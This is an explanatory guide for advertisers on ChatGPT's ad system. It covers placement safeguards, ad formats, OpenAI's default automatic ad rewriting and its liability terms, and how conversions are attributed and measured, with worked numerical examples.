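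OpenAI's "placement guardrails" check whether a conversation is suitable for advertising. They apply in addition to both the policy filters for individual ads and the last check before display. An ad for boots could pass every test of the ad itself and still not appear because the conversation is unsuitable.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published error rates for any of these safeguards. Judging them would require both the share of sensitive conversations that still show an ad and the share of harmless conversations in which ads are blocked by mistake. Stricter screening lowers the first rate but raises the second, which reduces OpenAI's revenue.

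Even a very good filter would let some ads into sensitive conversations at ChatGPT's scale. If ChatGPT had 10 million such conversations in a day and its guardrails caught 99.9% of them, it would miss 10,000. At the 4.47% rate that Adthena measured, ads would appear in about 450 of those. The 10 million and 99.9% figures are invented, but they show how OpenAI can truthfully tell advertisers that "our safeguards are designed to prevent" such ads even if the safeguards regularly fail.

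Adthena's figure doesn't measure how well the guardrails work. An answer may have no ad because the topic was sensitive, because no advertiser wanted it or because the ad arrived late. Outsiders could get a better estimate by writing many sensitive conversations, running them through test accounts that do see ads on ordinary topics, and counting the ads that appear. This would measure how often the system fails on their scripts, which may be easier or harder than real conversations.

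Advertisers have a related worry, which the industry calls brand suitability. An airline may not want its ad to appear in a conversation about plane crashes, even if the user is only curious and no one is vulnerable. OpenAI offers a feature called Negative Phrases, which lets advertisers that qualify and have narrow placement requirements list phrases they want to avoid. But advertisers can't see the queries that the system writes, so they have to guess which phrases to list and may never learn which ones they missed.

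OpenAI is also working with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS), two companies that check for advertisers where their ads appear. *OpenAI to test ads during ChatGPT image generation in US this month* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the two were still preparing pilots in early October. On the open web, these companies can load and read the page where an ad ran, but ChatGPT conversations are private, and OpenAI has promised not to show them to advertisers. The pilots will need a way to judge conversations without exposing them, perhaps by having OpenAI run the test and report only totals. In that case, advertisers would want to know who chose the conversations in the sample and whether the outside company could check OpenAI's labels.

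## Choosing an ad format

Advertisers can choose what their ad looks like and what opens when someone clicks it, but not which conversation it appears in. Anyone creating an ad in Ads Manager can use one image or several. Retailers can instead upload a product feed, a file listing their goods with prices, pictures and links, and OpenAI's system builds ads from it. OpenAI is also testing two other formats with a limited group of advertisers.

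| Format | Who can use it | Where it appears | What a click opens | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-image ad | Any advertiser | Below an answer | One web page | Standard format |
| Multi-image ad | Any advertiser | Below an answer | The same web page for every image | Open beta since 26 October |
| Product carousel | Retailers with a product feed | Below an answer | The page for the chosen product | Feeds are in beta; OpenAI's system decides when to show a carousel |
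| Visual ad during image generation | A first group of advertisers | On screen while ChatGPT makes a picture | Probably the advertiser's website, through a "Learn more" button | US test, live by 10 November |
| Sponsored Agent | Selected advertisers | In a separate chat, after a click on an ad | A conversation with the business's AI agent | Test, announced in September |

### Single-image ads

A single-image ad has one headline, one description and one link. OpenAI's *Launch Campaigns* gives these limits for advertisers who upload many ads at once from a spreadsheet:

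| Part of the ad | Limit | OpenAI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 50 characters | 16–24 characters |
| Description | 100 characters | 32–48 characters |
| Image | Square PNG or JPG, up to 1200 × 1200 pixels | A simple picture that matches the text |

A checklist later in the same guide presents the recommended lengths as limits, so it is safer to keep to them. The line suggested earlier for the shoe retailer, "Waterproof boots in wide fittings, delivered across Chile", has 57 characters, which is too long for a headline and nine over the recommended length for a description. The retailer could use "Wide waterproof boots" (21 characters) as the headline and mention delivery in the description.

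The landing page must work, and it must not block OAI-AdsBot or OAI-SearchBot, the programs OpenAI uses to visit web pages. A shop could break this rule without knowing it if its security software blocks unfamiliar bots.

In May, OpenAI began testing a larger image and an optional button such as "shop now" or "book now", according to Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT*. In late November, it added a "Learn more" button to single-image ads, according to Schwartz's (2026) *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More*.

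This format suits a business with one offer that a single picture can explain. It can also suit a business with several offers, because each ad can have its own text and link. OpenAI encourages advertisers to make many ads, each with a different angle, so the system has more chances to find a relevant one.

### Multi-image ads

To make a multi-image ad, the advertiser selects "Multiple images" under "Ad format" in Ads Manager and uploads four to six square images. The ad has one headline and one description, which follow the same rules as in a single-image ad. Clicking any of the images opens the same destination URL. "Learn more" is the only button available.

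The format is available for all three goals of a standard campaign: Reach, Clicks and Conversions. Advertisers pay for impressions in Reach campaigns, use Clicks campaigns to get website visits, and use Conversions campaigns to get actions such as purchases. They can therefore try several images without changing their campaign goal.

Advertisers often add tracking tags to a link, which are short labels that their website's analytics software uses to identify where a visitor came from. All the images in a multi-image ad share one link and therefore the same tags, so the advertiser can see that a visitor came from the ad but not which image they clicked. This makes it hard to learn which image is most effective.

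People can also mistake one ad format for another. In early December Brodie Clark, who posts sightings of new ad formats, shared a ChatGPT ad that resembled a product carousel but led to the advertiser's homepage. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Testing More Visual ChatGPT Ads*, interpreted it as a test of buttons on ads with several images. It may have been a multi-image ad, since OpenAI's rules for that format specify several pictures, one link and a "Learn more" button. Someone who clicked a product in the ad would have had to find it again on the website. OpenAI advises advertisers to link to a relevant product, collection or content page rather than a generic homepage.

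### Product feeds and carousels

A product feed is more work to set up, but it spares a large retailer from writing every ad. OpenAI's *Create Campaigns from Product Feeds* describes the process:

1. In Ads Manager, the retailer creates a feed and fills it by uploading a file, giving the web address of a file that it keeps up to date, or setting up an automatic transfer between servers.
2. Ads Manager processes the feed, which takes from a few minutes to a few hours, and reports errors.
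3. The retailer creates a campaign of the "Product feed" type.
4. In each ad group, the retailer uses filters to select products. A shoe shop could put its walking boots in one group and its school shoes in another.
5. The retailer makes one template for the group. OpenAI's system fills it with each product's details and picture.

The finished ads can show the product's name, image, price, sale price and star rating. OpenAI uses the feed only for ads during the beta, so it doesn't affect ChatGPT's ordinary product suggestions.

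Products in a feed expire after two weeks, so OpenAI recommends one of the two methods that update automatically. A shop that uploaded a file by hand on 1 December and didn't renew it would lose its ads in the middle of the Christmas season. New feed campaigns can target only whole countries, so a shop that delivers only in Lima would also pay for clicks from the rest of Peru. Labelling products "Lima" would not help, because labels control which products are advertised, not who sees the ads.

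OpenAI started testing the carousel in early August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Updates* (2026). It shows several products from one retailer side by side. Digiday's *OpenAI brings product carousels to ChatGPT ads* reports that retailers can supply the products, but OpenAI's system decides whether to show one or several. Digiday expects that competing retailers could eventually share a carousel. OpenAI has separately tested placements that group ads from different advertisers, so a row of ads may come from more than one company.

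Small shops may find it harder to use a feed. GoDataFeed, which helps retailers manage product feeds, tells customers in Sarah B's *How to submit my GoDataFeed feed to ChatGPT Ads?* that a ChatGPT feed needs at least 1,000 products. That minimum may be out of date, because the guide also says that feeds must be sent by server transfer, which is no longer the only method. OpenAI's current instructions give no minimum, though they describe feeds as designed for retailers with large or frequently changing catalogues.

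Shops on the e-commerce platform Shopify can use its ChatGPT Ads app, which draws on their existing Shopify catalogue, so they don't have to enter their products again. The app was at first only for sellers in the United States, but it became available in other countries with ChatGPT ads on 23 September, according to a report on the South Korean news site iNews24, 최 (2026), *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*.

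### Six products or six views of one

If a gift shop advertises a teapot, a rug and four other products in one multi-image ad, someone who clicks the teapot reaches the same page as someone who clicks the rug. The products also share the same text, which is a problem because OpenAI uses an ad's wording to match it to conversations. A headline broad enough for all six, such as "Gifts for the home", would be a poor match for someone asking which teapots don't drip.

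With a product feed, each item has its own name, price and page. The system can show a single teapot to someone asking about teapots, or a carousel to someone looking for a wedding present. In both formats, clicking an item takes the buyer to that product's page.

If the shop can't use a feed, it can make six single-image ads, each with its own headline and link. This takes a morning for six products but is impractical for 2,000, especially when prices change. Ads Manager may suggest a draft based on the text and images on the shop's website.

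An ad with several images suits a hotel with six good photographs. The bedroom, pool, terrace, breakfast room, garden and view all help sell the same stay, and every click can lead to the same booking page. The headline could be "Lakeside hotel near Puno" (24 characters), with the description "Rooms from $70 with breakfast and a lake view" (45 characters). A single-image ad would show only one of the photographs, and a product feed would be little use because the hotel has one property and is not a retailer.

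The shoe retailer could use either format. A multi-image ad suits six photographs of the same boot, showing the sole, the lining and the wide fitting. Six different boots need separate links, unless the retailer has a page that shows all six and is happy for people to choose there.

### Ads shown while ChatGPT makes an image

OpenAI has begun selling image ads that appear while users wait for ChatGPT to make a picture. It announced the format on 5 October and said the ads could show a product, how people use it or the experience it makes possible. OpenAI promised to label the ads and keep them separate from the picture the user asked for, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*.

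The ads were live by 10 November, when Schwartz (2026) described one in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads*. It appeared under the words "Here's an ad while we create your image" and disappeared once the image was ready. Another user, Juozas Kaziukėnas, saw an ad for pet food in a conversation that he said was unrelated to dogs.

One mismatch doesn't show how often the system chooses the wrong ad, but good matches may be harder to find with this format. Someone who asks for waterproof boots usually wants boots, while someone who asks for a picture of a mountain could be a hiker, a teacher or a person designing a birthday card. The format therefore seems to suit products with wide appeal that people can understand at a glance, such as food or holidays. It suits complicated products less well, because the ad may disappear before the user finishes reading it.

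Businesses outside the test can't base their plans on this format yet, but they can prepare for it by taking photographs that make sense without much text. Those photographs would also be useful in a multi-image ad.

### Sponsored Agents

Clicking on a Sponsored Agent ad opens a ChatGPT conversation, instead of a web page, with an AI agent set up to answer on behalf of the business. OpenAI announced the test in *Reimagining advertising with AI* on 16 September. Kaziukėnas had found an "Agent" campaign type in some advertisers' accounts in July.

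The iNews24 report says that users can ask the agent about a product's specifications and uses, compare options and then go to the company's website. OpenAI labels the conversation as advertising and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat. This protects the user's privacy, but the woman in Santiago might have to repeat to a boot retailer's agent that she has wide feet and $100 to spend. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* says that an agent can also collect contact details from potential customers.

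This format would be most useful for things people ask questions about before they buy, such as a software subscription, an insurance policy or a hotel stay with a dog. It is of little use to someone buying a $12 teapot. The business also has to keep the agent's information up to date, because an agent that quotes last year's room rates could lose a booking or start a dispute.

The September test was limited to some advertisers in the United States. On 25 November, OpenAI told advertisers that the agents themselves, which it calls Business Agents, were expanding abroad. The agents could reach a country before the ads that open them, so a business outside the United States should check whether its account offers an "Agent" campaign before building an agent.

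### Evidence on how the formats perform

OpenAI says that ads made from product feeds have been "among the strongest-performing ads" in its program, but the format may not be the cause. Feed advertisers are retailers with large catalogues, and an ad showing a lamp and its price might well attract more clicks than an ad for accounting software, whatever the format.

The only figures OpenAI has given to support the claim come from one unnamed direct-to-consumer brand. After the brand moved from standard ads to feed ads, its click-through rate doubled and its cost per click halved, according to an OpenAI email that Search Engine Roundtable (2026) published in June. OpenAI chose the example and didn't give the original click-through rate or the number of impressions. The email also predates the carousel test by about two months, so the result can't show that carousels work better than single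 products.

The higher click rate may itself explain the lower price per click. Under the auction formula given earlier, doubling an ad's chance of a click halves its price per click, as long as the runner-up stays the same. The price per click also halves if the brand pays by impression, because the same money buys twice as many clicks. Neither figure measures whether the extra visitors bought anything.

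Other success stories are even less useful for choosing a format. OpenAI reports that more than 10% of clicks led to a sign-up for Jotform, which makes online forms, and that each sign-up cost about 30% less than through paid search (*Jotform builds a new discovery and acquisition playbook*). Those figures don't compare one ChatGPT format with another. When OpenAI announced the visual format in October, it also published results for WeightWatchers and other brands, but the test of that format had not yet started, so the results don't show how well it works.

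OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any results for multi-image ads. A hotel that wants to know whether six pictures work better than one can run both versions with the same headline, description and landing page, and put a different tracking tag on each link. It should wait for a reasonable number of clicks before choosing. If each version had 20,000 impressions, and the one-picture ad got 100 clicks and the six-picture ad 115, the difference could easily be chance. 100 clicks against 150 would be much stronger evidence that the extra pictures made people more likely to click, though the hotel would still need to compare bookings.

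## Deciding whether to let OpenAI change an ad automatically

Since 30 October, OpenAI has been able to change ads automatically in new and existing self-serve campaigns unless the advertiser opts out. Because of these changes, called creative enhancements, people using ChatGPT might see a different headline from the one the hotel near Puno chose and land on a different page.

OpenAI announced the default in an email to advertisers on 20 October. Schwartz (2026) published the email the same day in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Enabling Creative Enhancements*. The system uses the existing ad and its landing page to adapt the message to the conversation or the user's interests. It may prepare versions in advance or write them during the conversation, and both kinds can run without the advertiser's approval.

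*ChatGPT Ads Creative Enhancements Turn On October 30* (2026), from the marketing site Digital Matters, quotes an example from OpenAI's help page on the feature. In a chat about weeknight meals, the headline "Fresh groceries delivered" becomes "Groceries for quick weeknight dinners". The new headline fits the conversation better, but it no longer mentions delivery, which may be the main reason to use the shop. Advertisers also won't get a preview of every variation, according to the help page.

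### The four changes and how they can fail

**Text.** The system may write new headlines and descriptions. For the woman in Santiago, it might change the shoe retailer's "Wide waterproof boots" to "Boots for five days in Patagonia". That is a good headline if the boots can take five days of rough ground, but a false claim if the retailer sells them for day walks. The retailer may first hear of the false claim from a customer who returns the boots and quotes the headline.

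The risk is greater when someone has already checked the wording. Digital Matters, which writes mainly for nonprofits and associations, mentions training ads that must describe course credits exactly and fundraising ads that must match a grant agreement. Required disclosures are especially easy to lose, because they take up scarce space and rarely make an ad more relevant. A missing disclosure wouldn't show up in the sales figures, so the advertiser would have to see the ad or hear from someone who had.

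Translation could be valuable in the countries OpenAI added in October. The Pakistani retailer from the earlier example could reach people in Bangladesh who chat in Bengali, without hiring a translator. But OpenAI offers to translate only the ad, not the shop's website or customer service. Signs of trouble would include many clicks followed by very short visits, and messages in a language that none of the staff can read. A mistranslated guarantee could go unnoticed until a customer tried to use it, so the retailer should ask a Bengali speaker to read any translated version it can find.

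OpenAI may resize an image to fit the ad format. This is the least worrying change, but a logo or text near the edge may not fit the new shape. A screenshot of the resized ad would show the problem, and keeping important details away from the edges should prevent it.

**Destination URLs.** The system may send people to another relevant page on the advertiser's website. This could help a business that links every ad to its homepage, because someone asking about wide boots could go straight to them. However, many websites have pages that nobody maintains, such as the old event pages and expired early-bird prices that Digital Matters mentions. The website's analytics would show visitors from ChatGPT arriving on pages the advertiser didn't choose.

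A changed link can also break the rules. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) don't allow an approved food-delivery ad to link to alcohol delivery, so a grocery shop that also sells wine has to consider whether the system could make that change.

Changed links may also lose their tracking tags. OpenAI tells advertisers to add these tags to each ad's destination URL, but Digital Matters found no explanation of what happens to them when the system picks another page. Southern still listed tracking as an open question on the day the default took effect. If the tags disappear, Ads Manager will report the usual number of clicks, but the website's analytics will show fewer visits from the campaign and more from unknown sources. Advertisers can inspect a link in ChatGPT's iPhone app by opening the ad, tapping "Share" and copying the full address. A link tailored to a chat may also reveal something about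 that chat, which is a privacy problem.

### Why an advertiser might leave it on

The best argument for creative enhancements is that a single ad can't suit every conversation. OpenAI recommends writing many ads with different angles, but that's a lot of work for a busy shop owner. With the setting on, OpenAI could adapt one ad about boots for a hiker, a birdwatcher or someone who walks a dog in the rain. The shop might then compete in conversations where its original wording would seem irrelevant.

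OpenAI also benefits from automatic ad changes. Digiday's *OpenAI moves to automate ad creative* explains that more versions of each ad give a platform's auctions more options and bring in more revenue. Under the auction formula given earlier, OpenAI earns more when a rewritten ad fills a space that would have stayed empty, or when a losing ad becomes a stronger runner-up and raises the price for the winner. It earns no more from a showing when the winning ad becomes more attractive, because the price per click falls to match. An advertiser that benefits from its own rewritten ads could therefore still pay more because other advertisers' ads were rewritten.

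### How to opt out

Advertisers can change the setting for the whole account and for individual campaigns:

1. Open the account settings in Ads Manager and turn off creative enhancements. This changes the account's default.
2. Check the setting in every campaign, because a campaign's own setting takes priority over the account default.
3. Allow time for the change. Under OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* (2026), changes to a campaign can take up to one business day to take effect, and the advertiser still pays for clicks in the meantime.

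The combinations work as follows:

| Account default | Campaign's own setting | Can OpenAI change the ads? |
|---|---|---|
| On | None | Yes |
| On | Off | No |
| Off | None | No |
| Off | On | Yes |

An advertiser who turns off only the account setting could miss the last case. OpenAI promised to preserve opt-outs that advertisers had already made at either level, but they can confirm in a minute that it did.

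The email describes creative enhancements as one setting and doesn't mention separate controls for the four changes. An advertiser who wants translations but not new links may have to accept both or neither. The email covers only self-serve campaigns, so a business that buys through Aleph or an agency should ask whether the feature applies to its ads and who can turn it off.

If an advertiser opts out, the *Advertising Terms* still allow OpenAI to decide the ad's format, size, labelling and presentation. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads With AI Descriptive Heading* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing descriptive headings above ads in August, and assumed that AI wrote them. The October email doesn't mention those headings, so they may appear whether or not the advertiser opts out.

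### What experiments say about machine-written ads

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any results for creative enhancements. The nearest large test comes from Meta. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) studied a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. They trained a language model, AdLlama, on past Facebook ads that differed only in their wording, and rewarded it for writing text likely to attract clicks.

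For ten weeks in early 2024, the researchers randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an older model that imitated examples of good ads. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad versions. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for that relative increase, based on the paper's standard error, is wide, from just under 1% to about 13%.

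This is good evidence that training a model on clicks produces ads that get more clicks. It doesn't show that machine-written ads do better than human ones, because both groups had an AI tool. It also doesn't show what happens when nobody checks the text, since Meta's advertisers chose which versions to run and could edit them or ignore them all. The researchers didn't measure whether the extra clicks led to sales. They used clicks because purchases are rarer and give noisier data.

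In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, Liu, Haque and colleagues at Amazon (2025) came closer to the comparison an advertiser would want. They tested standard template ads against ads that a language model had written for specific searches. Across 10,000 search terms, the model-written ads got 8% more clicks on phones and 9% more on desktop computers. But the search engine also showed them 8% more often on phones and 12% more often on desktops, and the click-through rate didn't change significantly. The extra clicks seem to have come from the ads appearing more often, not from persuading more of the people who saw them.

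The same study gives a rare estimate of how often such systems produce unacceptable text. Human reviewers rejected 2.79% of 150,000 texts, and about 14% of the rejections were for overclaiming, or about one text in every 260. That rate would be tolerable for a shop with three ads that someone reads before they run, but a system that writes a new version for each conversation could produce 260 texts in a morning, including about one that overclaims.

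An earlier version of Amazon's system did worse, and in about 10% of cases its ads didn't match the products on the landing page. For the search term "Stanley Cup", it confused the ice hockey trophy with a brand of drinking cup. Amazon reduced the mismatches to 1% by giving the model the products shown on the shop's own search page. OpenAI's system also uses the landing page, which should help, but only if that page is accurate.

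Amazon's automated reviewer agreed with the human reviewers about 90% of the time, but it approved more than half of the texts they rejected (1.53% of all texts, out of the 2.79% rejected). This matters because OpenAI also relies mainly on automated systems to review ads.

Both studies used small models far behind those of late 2026, so OpenAI's system may well write better ads and make fewer mistakes. Neither tested ads in a chatbot, where the system can adapt its wording to a long conversation. Such tailoring doesn't always help. In a survey experiment, *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people gave a product a higher average rating when an AI-written ad matched their personality on openness (4.14 against 3.71). When the ads targeted neuroticism, the matched ads scored slightly lower (3.84 against 4.00), but that difference could easily be chance.

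*Dynamic Click Destinations* (Pathak, Shiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that decides whether each ad click should open the advertiser's website or its app. Meta compared several policies in three-week tests, with 10% of user traffic in the test group and 10% in the comparison group. Compared with always opening the website, sending every click to the app reduced the total value of advertisers' conversions by 1.05%, while letting the best model choose for each click raised it by 0.54%.

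So a system can improve on a fixed destination, but the gain is small, about five extra sales per thousand if all sales are worth the same. Meta's model also learned from what people did after they clicked, which OpenAI can't do for an advertiser that doesn't report its conversions. Meta was also choosing only between a website and an app, which is less risky than choosing among all the pages of a website, some of them years out of date.

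### When more clicks make customers more expensive

More clicks can leave an advertiser worse off if the extra visitors are less likely to buy. Suppose a shop pays $3 a click and 4% of visitors place an order, so each order costs $3 ÷ 0.04 = $75 in advertising. If creative enhancements then bring in more people who aren't ready to buy and the conversion rate falls to 3.5%, the cost per order rises to $3 ÷ 0.035, or about $86, however many clicks the shop gets.

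| | Clicks | Advertising cost | Orders | Cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ad | 1,000 | $3,000 | 40 | $75 |
| Changed ad, 10% more clicks | 1,100 | $3,300 | 38.5 | $86 |
| Changed ad, 20% more clicks | 1,200 | $3,600 | 42 | $86 |

With 10% more clicks, the shop spends $300 more and gets fewer orders. With 20% more, it gets two extra orders for $600, or $300 each. An owner who looked only at clicks, or even orders, might think the change had worked.

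A lower price per click could make up for the lower conversion rate, but the price would have to fall to about $2.63 to keep the cost per order at $75. Under the auction formula, with the same runner-up, the price would fall that far if the changed ad were 14% more likely to get a click. An improvement of 6.7%, as in Meta's experiment, would reduce the price only to $2.81, and each order would still cost about $80. With that improvement, the cost per order would stay at or below $75 only if the conversion rate fell no lower than 3.75%.

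The shop would struggle to notice such a small drop in its own results. It would need about 23,000 clicks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 3.5% at the usual 5% significance level. At $3 a click, that is almost $70,000 per version. A business spending $50 a day would take more than three years to collect the clicks for one version.

### Who answers for a false claim

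OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published on 10 November, treat any version of an ad that the system applies to a campaign as the advertiser's own. The advertiser must make sure that the ad's claims, such as those about price, availability and expected results, are accurate and that it can support them. It must also provide any disclosure about AI-generated content that the law or OpenAI's policies require. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that its versions will be accurate, lawful or "consistent with your intended meaning".

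The *Advertising Terms*, which OpenAI updated on 15 October, make the advertiser "solely responsible" for AI-generated output, including output from tools that OpenAI turns on by default. If a competitor sues OpenAI over a false headline, the advertiser has to cover the damages and legal costs. OpenAI limits its liability to what the advertiser paid it in the previous six months, or about $9,000 for a business spending $50 a day. The terms exclude all OpenAI liability for beta services, which may include all of ChatGPT Ads. Advertisers in Brazil have separate terms.

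Getting money back for bad clicks is also difficult. An advertiser has 30 days to dispute a charge, so a shop that discovers in January that its November clicks went to an expired offer would be too late. OpenAI decides whether to make an adjustment, and any adjustment comes as advertising credit or a replacement ad.

Advertisers were already responsible for AI-written ads before October, but they could read them first. In June, according to Digiday, OpenAI's terms covered generated ads "that you approve or use" and made the advertiser responsible for reviewing them. A drafting tool that Search Engine Land described in July prompted the advertiser to review, edit and activate a suggested ad. The November terms also cover versions that OpenAI applies to a campaign, whether or not the advertiser has seen them.

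A contract between OpenAI and an advertiser doesn't bind customers or regulators. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has long expected advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. The shoe retailer can check a headline it wrote against the manufacturer's test results, but it can't check one that a system writes during a conversation and that the retailer never sees. A regulator or court might also hold OpenAI responsible for its part in writing the claim, but an advertiser would be unwise to count on that.

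OpenAI requires every ad to be truthful and consistent with its landing page. Its policies describe a review of the text, image and landing page when an advertiser uploads an ad, but text written during a conversation doesn't exist at that point. OpenAI also monitors ads after approval and may check each new version, though it hasn't explained how such checks work. Because a changed version counts as the advertiser's ad, a violation could presumably count against the advertiser's account.

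### Similar tools and advertisers' reactions

OpenAI is following larger advertising companies. Google's final URL expansion carries the same risk of sending people to pages the advertiser didn't choose, according to Digital Matters. Google has also tested replacing advertisers' descriptions with AI-written ones, and Search Engine Roundtable reported that advertisers mostly disliked them. The version of Meta's text tool that Jiang and colleagues tested gave advertisers more control than OpenAI's default does, because they saw every suggestion before it ran and could select up to five versions, including their own.

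OpenAI had already turned on another setting for advertisers, automatic advanced matching, which helps it link conversions to ads.

Most of the published reaction to creative enhancements came before they took effect. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026), a commentary from 21 October, predicted that the loss of control would unnerve some advertisers. Digital Matters advised readers to opt out if a lawyer, compliance team or board had reviewed their ads, or if they had chosen their landing pages deliberately. Five weeks after the change, no advertiser appears to have published a comparison of results with the setting on and off, or an example of a serious mistake. Mistakes would be hard for advertisers to find, so the lack of complaints is only weak evidence that the system works well.

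### Making the choice

A business should opt out if one wrong sentence in an ad could cost it more than the ads are likely to earn. This applies to most advertisers in health, finance and law, where OpenAI restricts advertising and sometimes asks for proof of a licence. It also applies to any business whose ads must carry a disclosure or whose website has old prices it can't easily remove.

The setting makes more sense for a shop with simple products, an accurate website and few people to write ads. Before leaving it on, the shop should delete or redirect expired pages and correct any exaggerated product descriptions, because the system may use both. The shop should also report its conversions to OpenAI so it can at least see its cost per order.

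Since campaigns can have their own settings, a business can try the feature on part of its advertising. It could run two similar campaigns, one with creative enhancements and one without, but the system may show the changed ads in different conversations and to different people. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), which describes a field test of 1,152 ads on the social network X, deals with the same difficulty by measuring how an ad performs with the audience the platform selects for it. That helps an advertiser decide which campaign to keep, but it doesn't show whether the new wording was better or the ads reached people more willing to buy.

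Few small businesses will get enough clicks to detect a modest difference, so they will learn more by looking for obvious mistakes. The shoe retailer could turn the feature off for its walking boots, because a careless promise about rough ground or bad weather might matter there, and leave it on for school shoes. For the first month, it could check each week which pages ChatGPT visitors land on, compare the clicks in Ads Manager with the tagged visits on its website, and ask customers who mention an ad to send a screenshot. If it finds a claim it can't support, it should turn the setting off for that campaign the same day and keep the screenshot.

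## Measuring whether an ad worked

The shoe retailer can count the visitors ChatGPT sends, but it wants to know how many boots the ads sold. The Conversions figure in Ads Manager counts the orders that OpenAI connected to an ad. That count may be far from the number of orders the ad caused.

### From a click to a figure in Ads Manager

Suppose the woman in Santiago clicks the boot ad on 3 December, leaves without buying, and comes back on 12 December to order a pair.

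The link she clicks contains the retailer's tracking tags. These can include placeholders such as {campaign_id}, which Ads Manager replaces with the campaign's number when the ad appears. OpenAI also adds its own click reference, called oppref, but Google Analytics doesn't use that reference to identify where a visit came from. Improvado (2026), which sells marketing data software, warns that a click without tags therefore looks like a visit from an unpaid link in a ChatGPT answer.

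The pixel is OpenAI code that the retailer adds to its web pages. It copies the click reference into a cookie, a small file that the woman's browser keeps for that website. When she orders nine days later, the pixel reads the cookie and sends the order and the reference to OpenAI. This fails if she has deleted her cookies or switched to another device, or if she has refused consent and the website passes her refusal on. The pixel treats consent as given by default, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads gains view-through conversions with a fixed 1-day window* (2026).

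With OpenAI's *Conversions API*, the retailer's server reports the order instead of the customer's browser. It can also report phone orders and sales in a physical shop. The API doesn't collect the click reference, so the retailer has to save it and send it with the order. OpenAI accepts only events from the past seven days, so a shop that uploaded its phone orders once a month would lose most of them. OpenAI recommends reporting orders from both the browser and the server, with the same ID for each order in both, so that it counts the order once.

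OpenAI credits an ad with a conversion only if it happens within a set time, called the attribution window. Advertisers can set this to 7, 14 or 30 days after a click. The woman's order counts under the two longer windows but not the 7-day one. Advertisers can also count purchases by people who saw the ad and bought within a day without clicking it. OpenAI calls these view-through conversions. Changing the window changes the reported results but doesn't affect bidding or how much the advertiser is charged.

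The order should appear in Ads Manager within 24 to 48 hours. By default it appears under 3 December, the date of the click, so a week's figures can keep growing long after it ends. With a 30-day window, results for early December are not complete until January.

In August, the Conversions total left out view-through conversions, as PPC Land reported, but it now includes them when the one-day view window is on. A retailer comparing August with November should switch that window off for both months. The total may also include modelled conversions, OpenAI's estimates for orders it couldn't connect directly to an ad. By late August, OpenAI had not published its method for these estimates or the share of the total they make up.

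A total of zero conversions may only mean that the retailer set up the wrong event. If the website reports an "order" but the campaign is set to count a "registration", OpenAI receives the orders but doesn't count them, and correcting the setting won't add the missed orders to the total. A test purchase before the launch would reveal the mistake.

### Matching buyers by their contact details

If the woman clicks the ad on her phone but orders on a laptop, the laptop has no cookie with the click reference. Automatic advanced matching gives OpenAI another way to connect the order to the ad. When she types her email address into the order form, the pixel detects it, hashes it in her browser and sends the hash to OpenAI.

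Hashing means putting text through a fixed calculation that produces a string of a set length. OpenAI uses SHA-256, which turns any email address into 64 characters. The same address always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one, so the address needs to be in lower case, without stray spaces, before hashing. The calculation can't practically be reversed, but OpenAI can hash an address it already has, presumably the one on her ChatGPT account, and check whether the two strings match. Hashing therefore doesn't make her anonymous to OpenAI, which is one reason people object to matching on privacy grounds.

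OpenAI made matching the default for new pixels, then switched it on for existing pixels on 17 August 2026. Advertisers learned the date from an email in the week of 3 August, according to PPC Land (2026), and had to opt out if they didn't want matching. The August version of OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* listed the steps as Tools, Conversions, Data Source and then "Edit pixel". By October, OpenAI had removed those instructions and widened its description of where the pixel looks for customer details, from website forms to "recognizable forms and other sources on your website".

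Better matching raises the number of reported conversions even when sales stay the same. If the shoe retailer's reported conversions rose from 40 in July to 50 in September, the ads may not have sold any more boots.

### Sales that would have happened anyway

A conversion is attributed if a rule connects it to an ad, and incremental if it would not have happened without the ad. If the woman had already chosen the retailer's boots and was about to order them when she saw the ad, her order would be attributed but not incremental.

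OpenAI uses last-touch attribution, which gives all the credit for a sale to the last qualifying ad interaction. Google and Meta measure their own ads separately, so all three companies could claim credit for the same order. Ad systems that target likely buyers, such as oCPC, can further overstate an ad's effect, because some of those people would have bought without seeing it. Digital Applied (2026) cites 225 regional tests by one measurement company, in which ads on searches for a brand's own name brought in a median of 70 cents in extra sales per dollar spent, the lowest return of any channel tested.

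Attribution can also miss sales that an ad caused. Someone may read the boot ad without clicking, remember the shop's name and search for it a week later. Hila Gil-Dotan, marketing chief of the company that owns the finance comparison site BestMoney, argues for measuring "lift, not last click" (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions*). Lift is the increase in sales caused by the ads.

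A business can measure lift by showing ads in some regions and not in others. Advertisers have been able to do this on ChatGPT since OpenAI introduced geo-targeting in May, as BlueAlpha's *How to Measure Whether ChatGPT Ads Actually Drive Revenue* (2026) points out. Suppose a furniture shop spends $15,000 on ads in half its regions for a month, and Ads Manager attributes 300 conversions to them. The shop's own records show these sales:

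| | Month before the test | Month of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with ads | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Regions without ads | 800 | 880 |

Sales rose by 10% in the regions without ads. If the other regions had grown at the same rate without ads, they would have had 1,100 sales. They had 1,200, so the ads caused about 100 sales.

- Cost per attributed conversion: $15,000 ÷ 300 = $50
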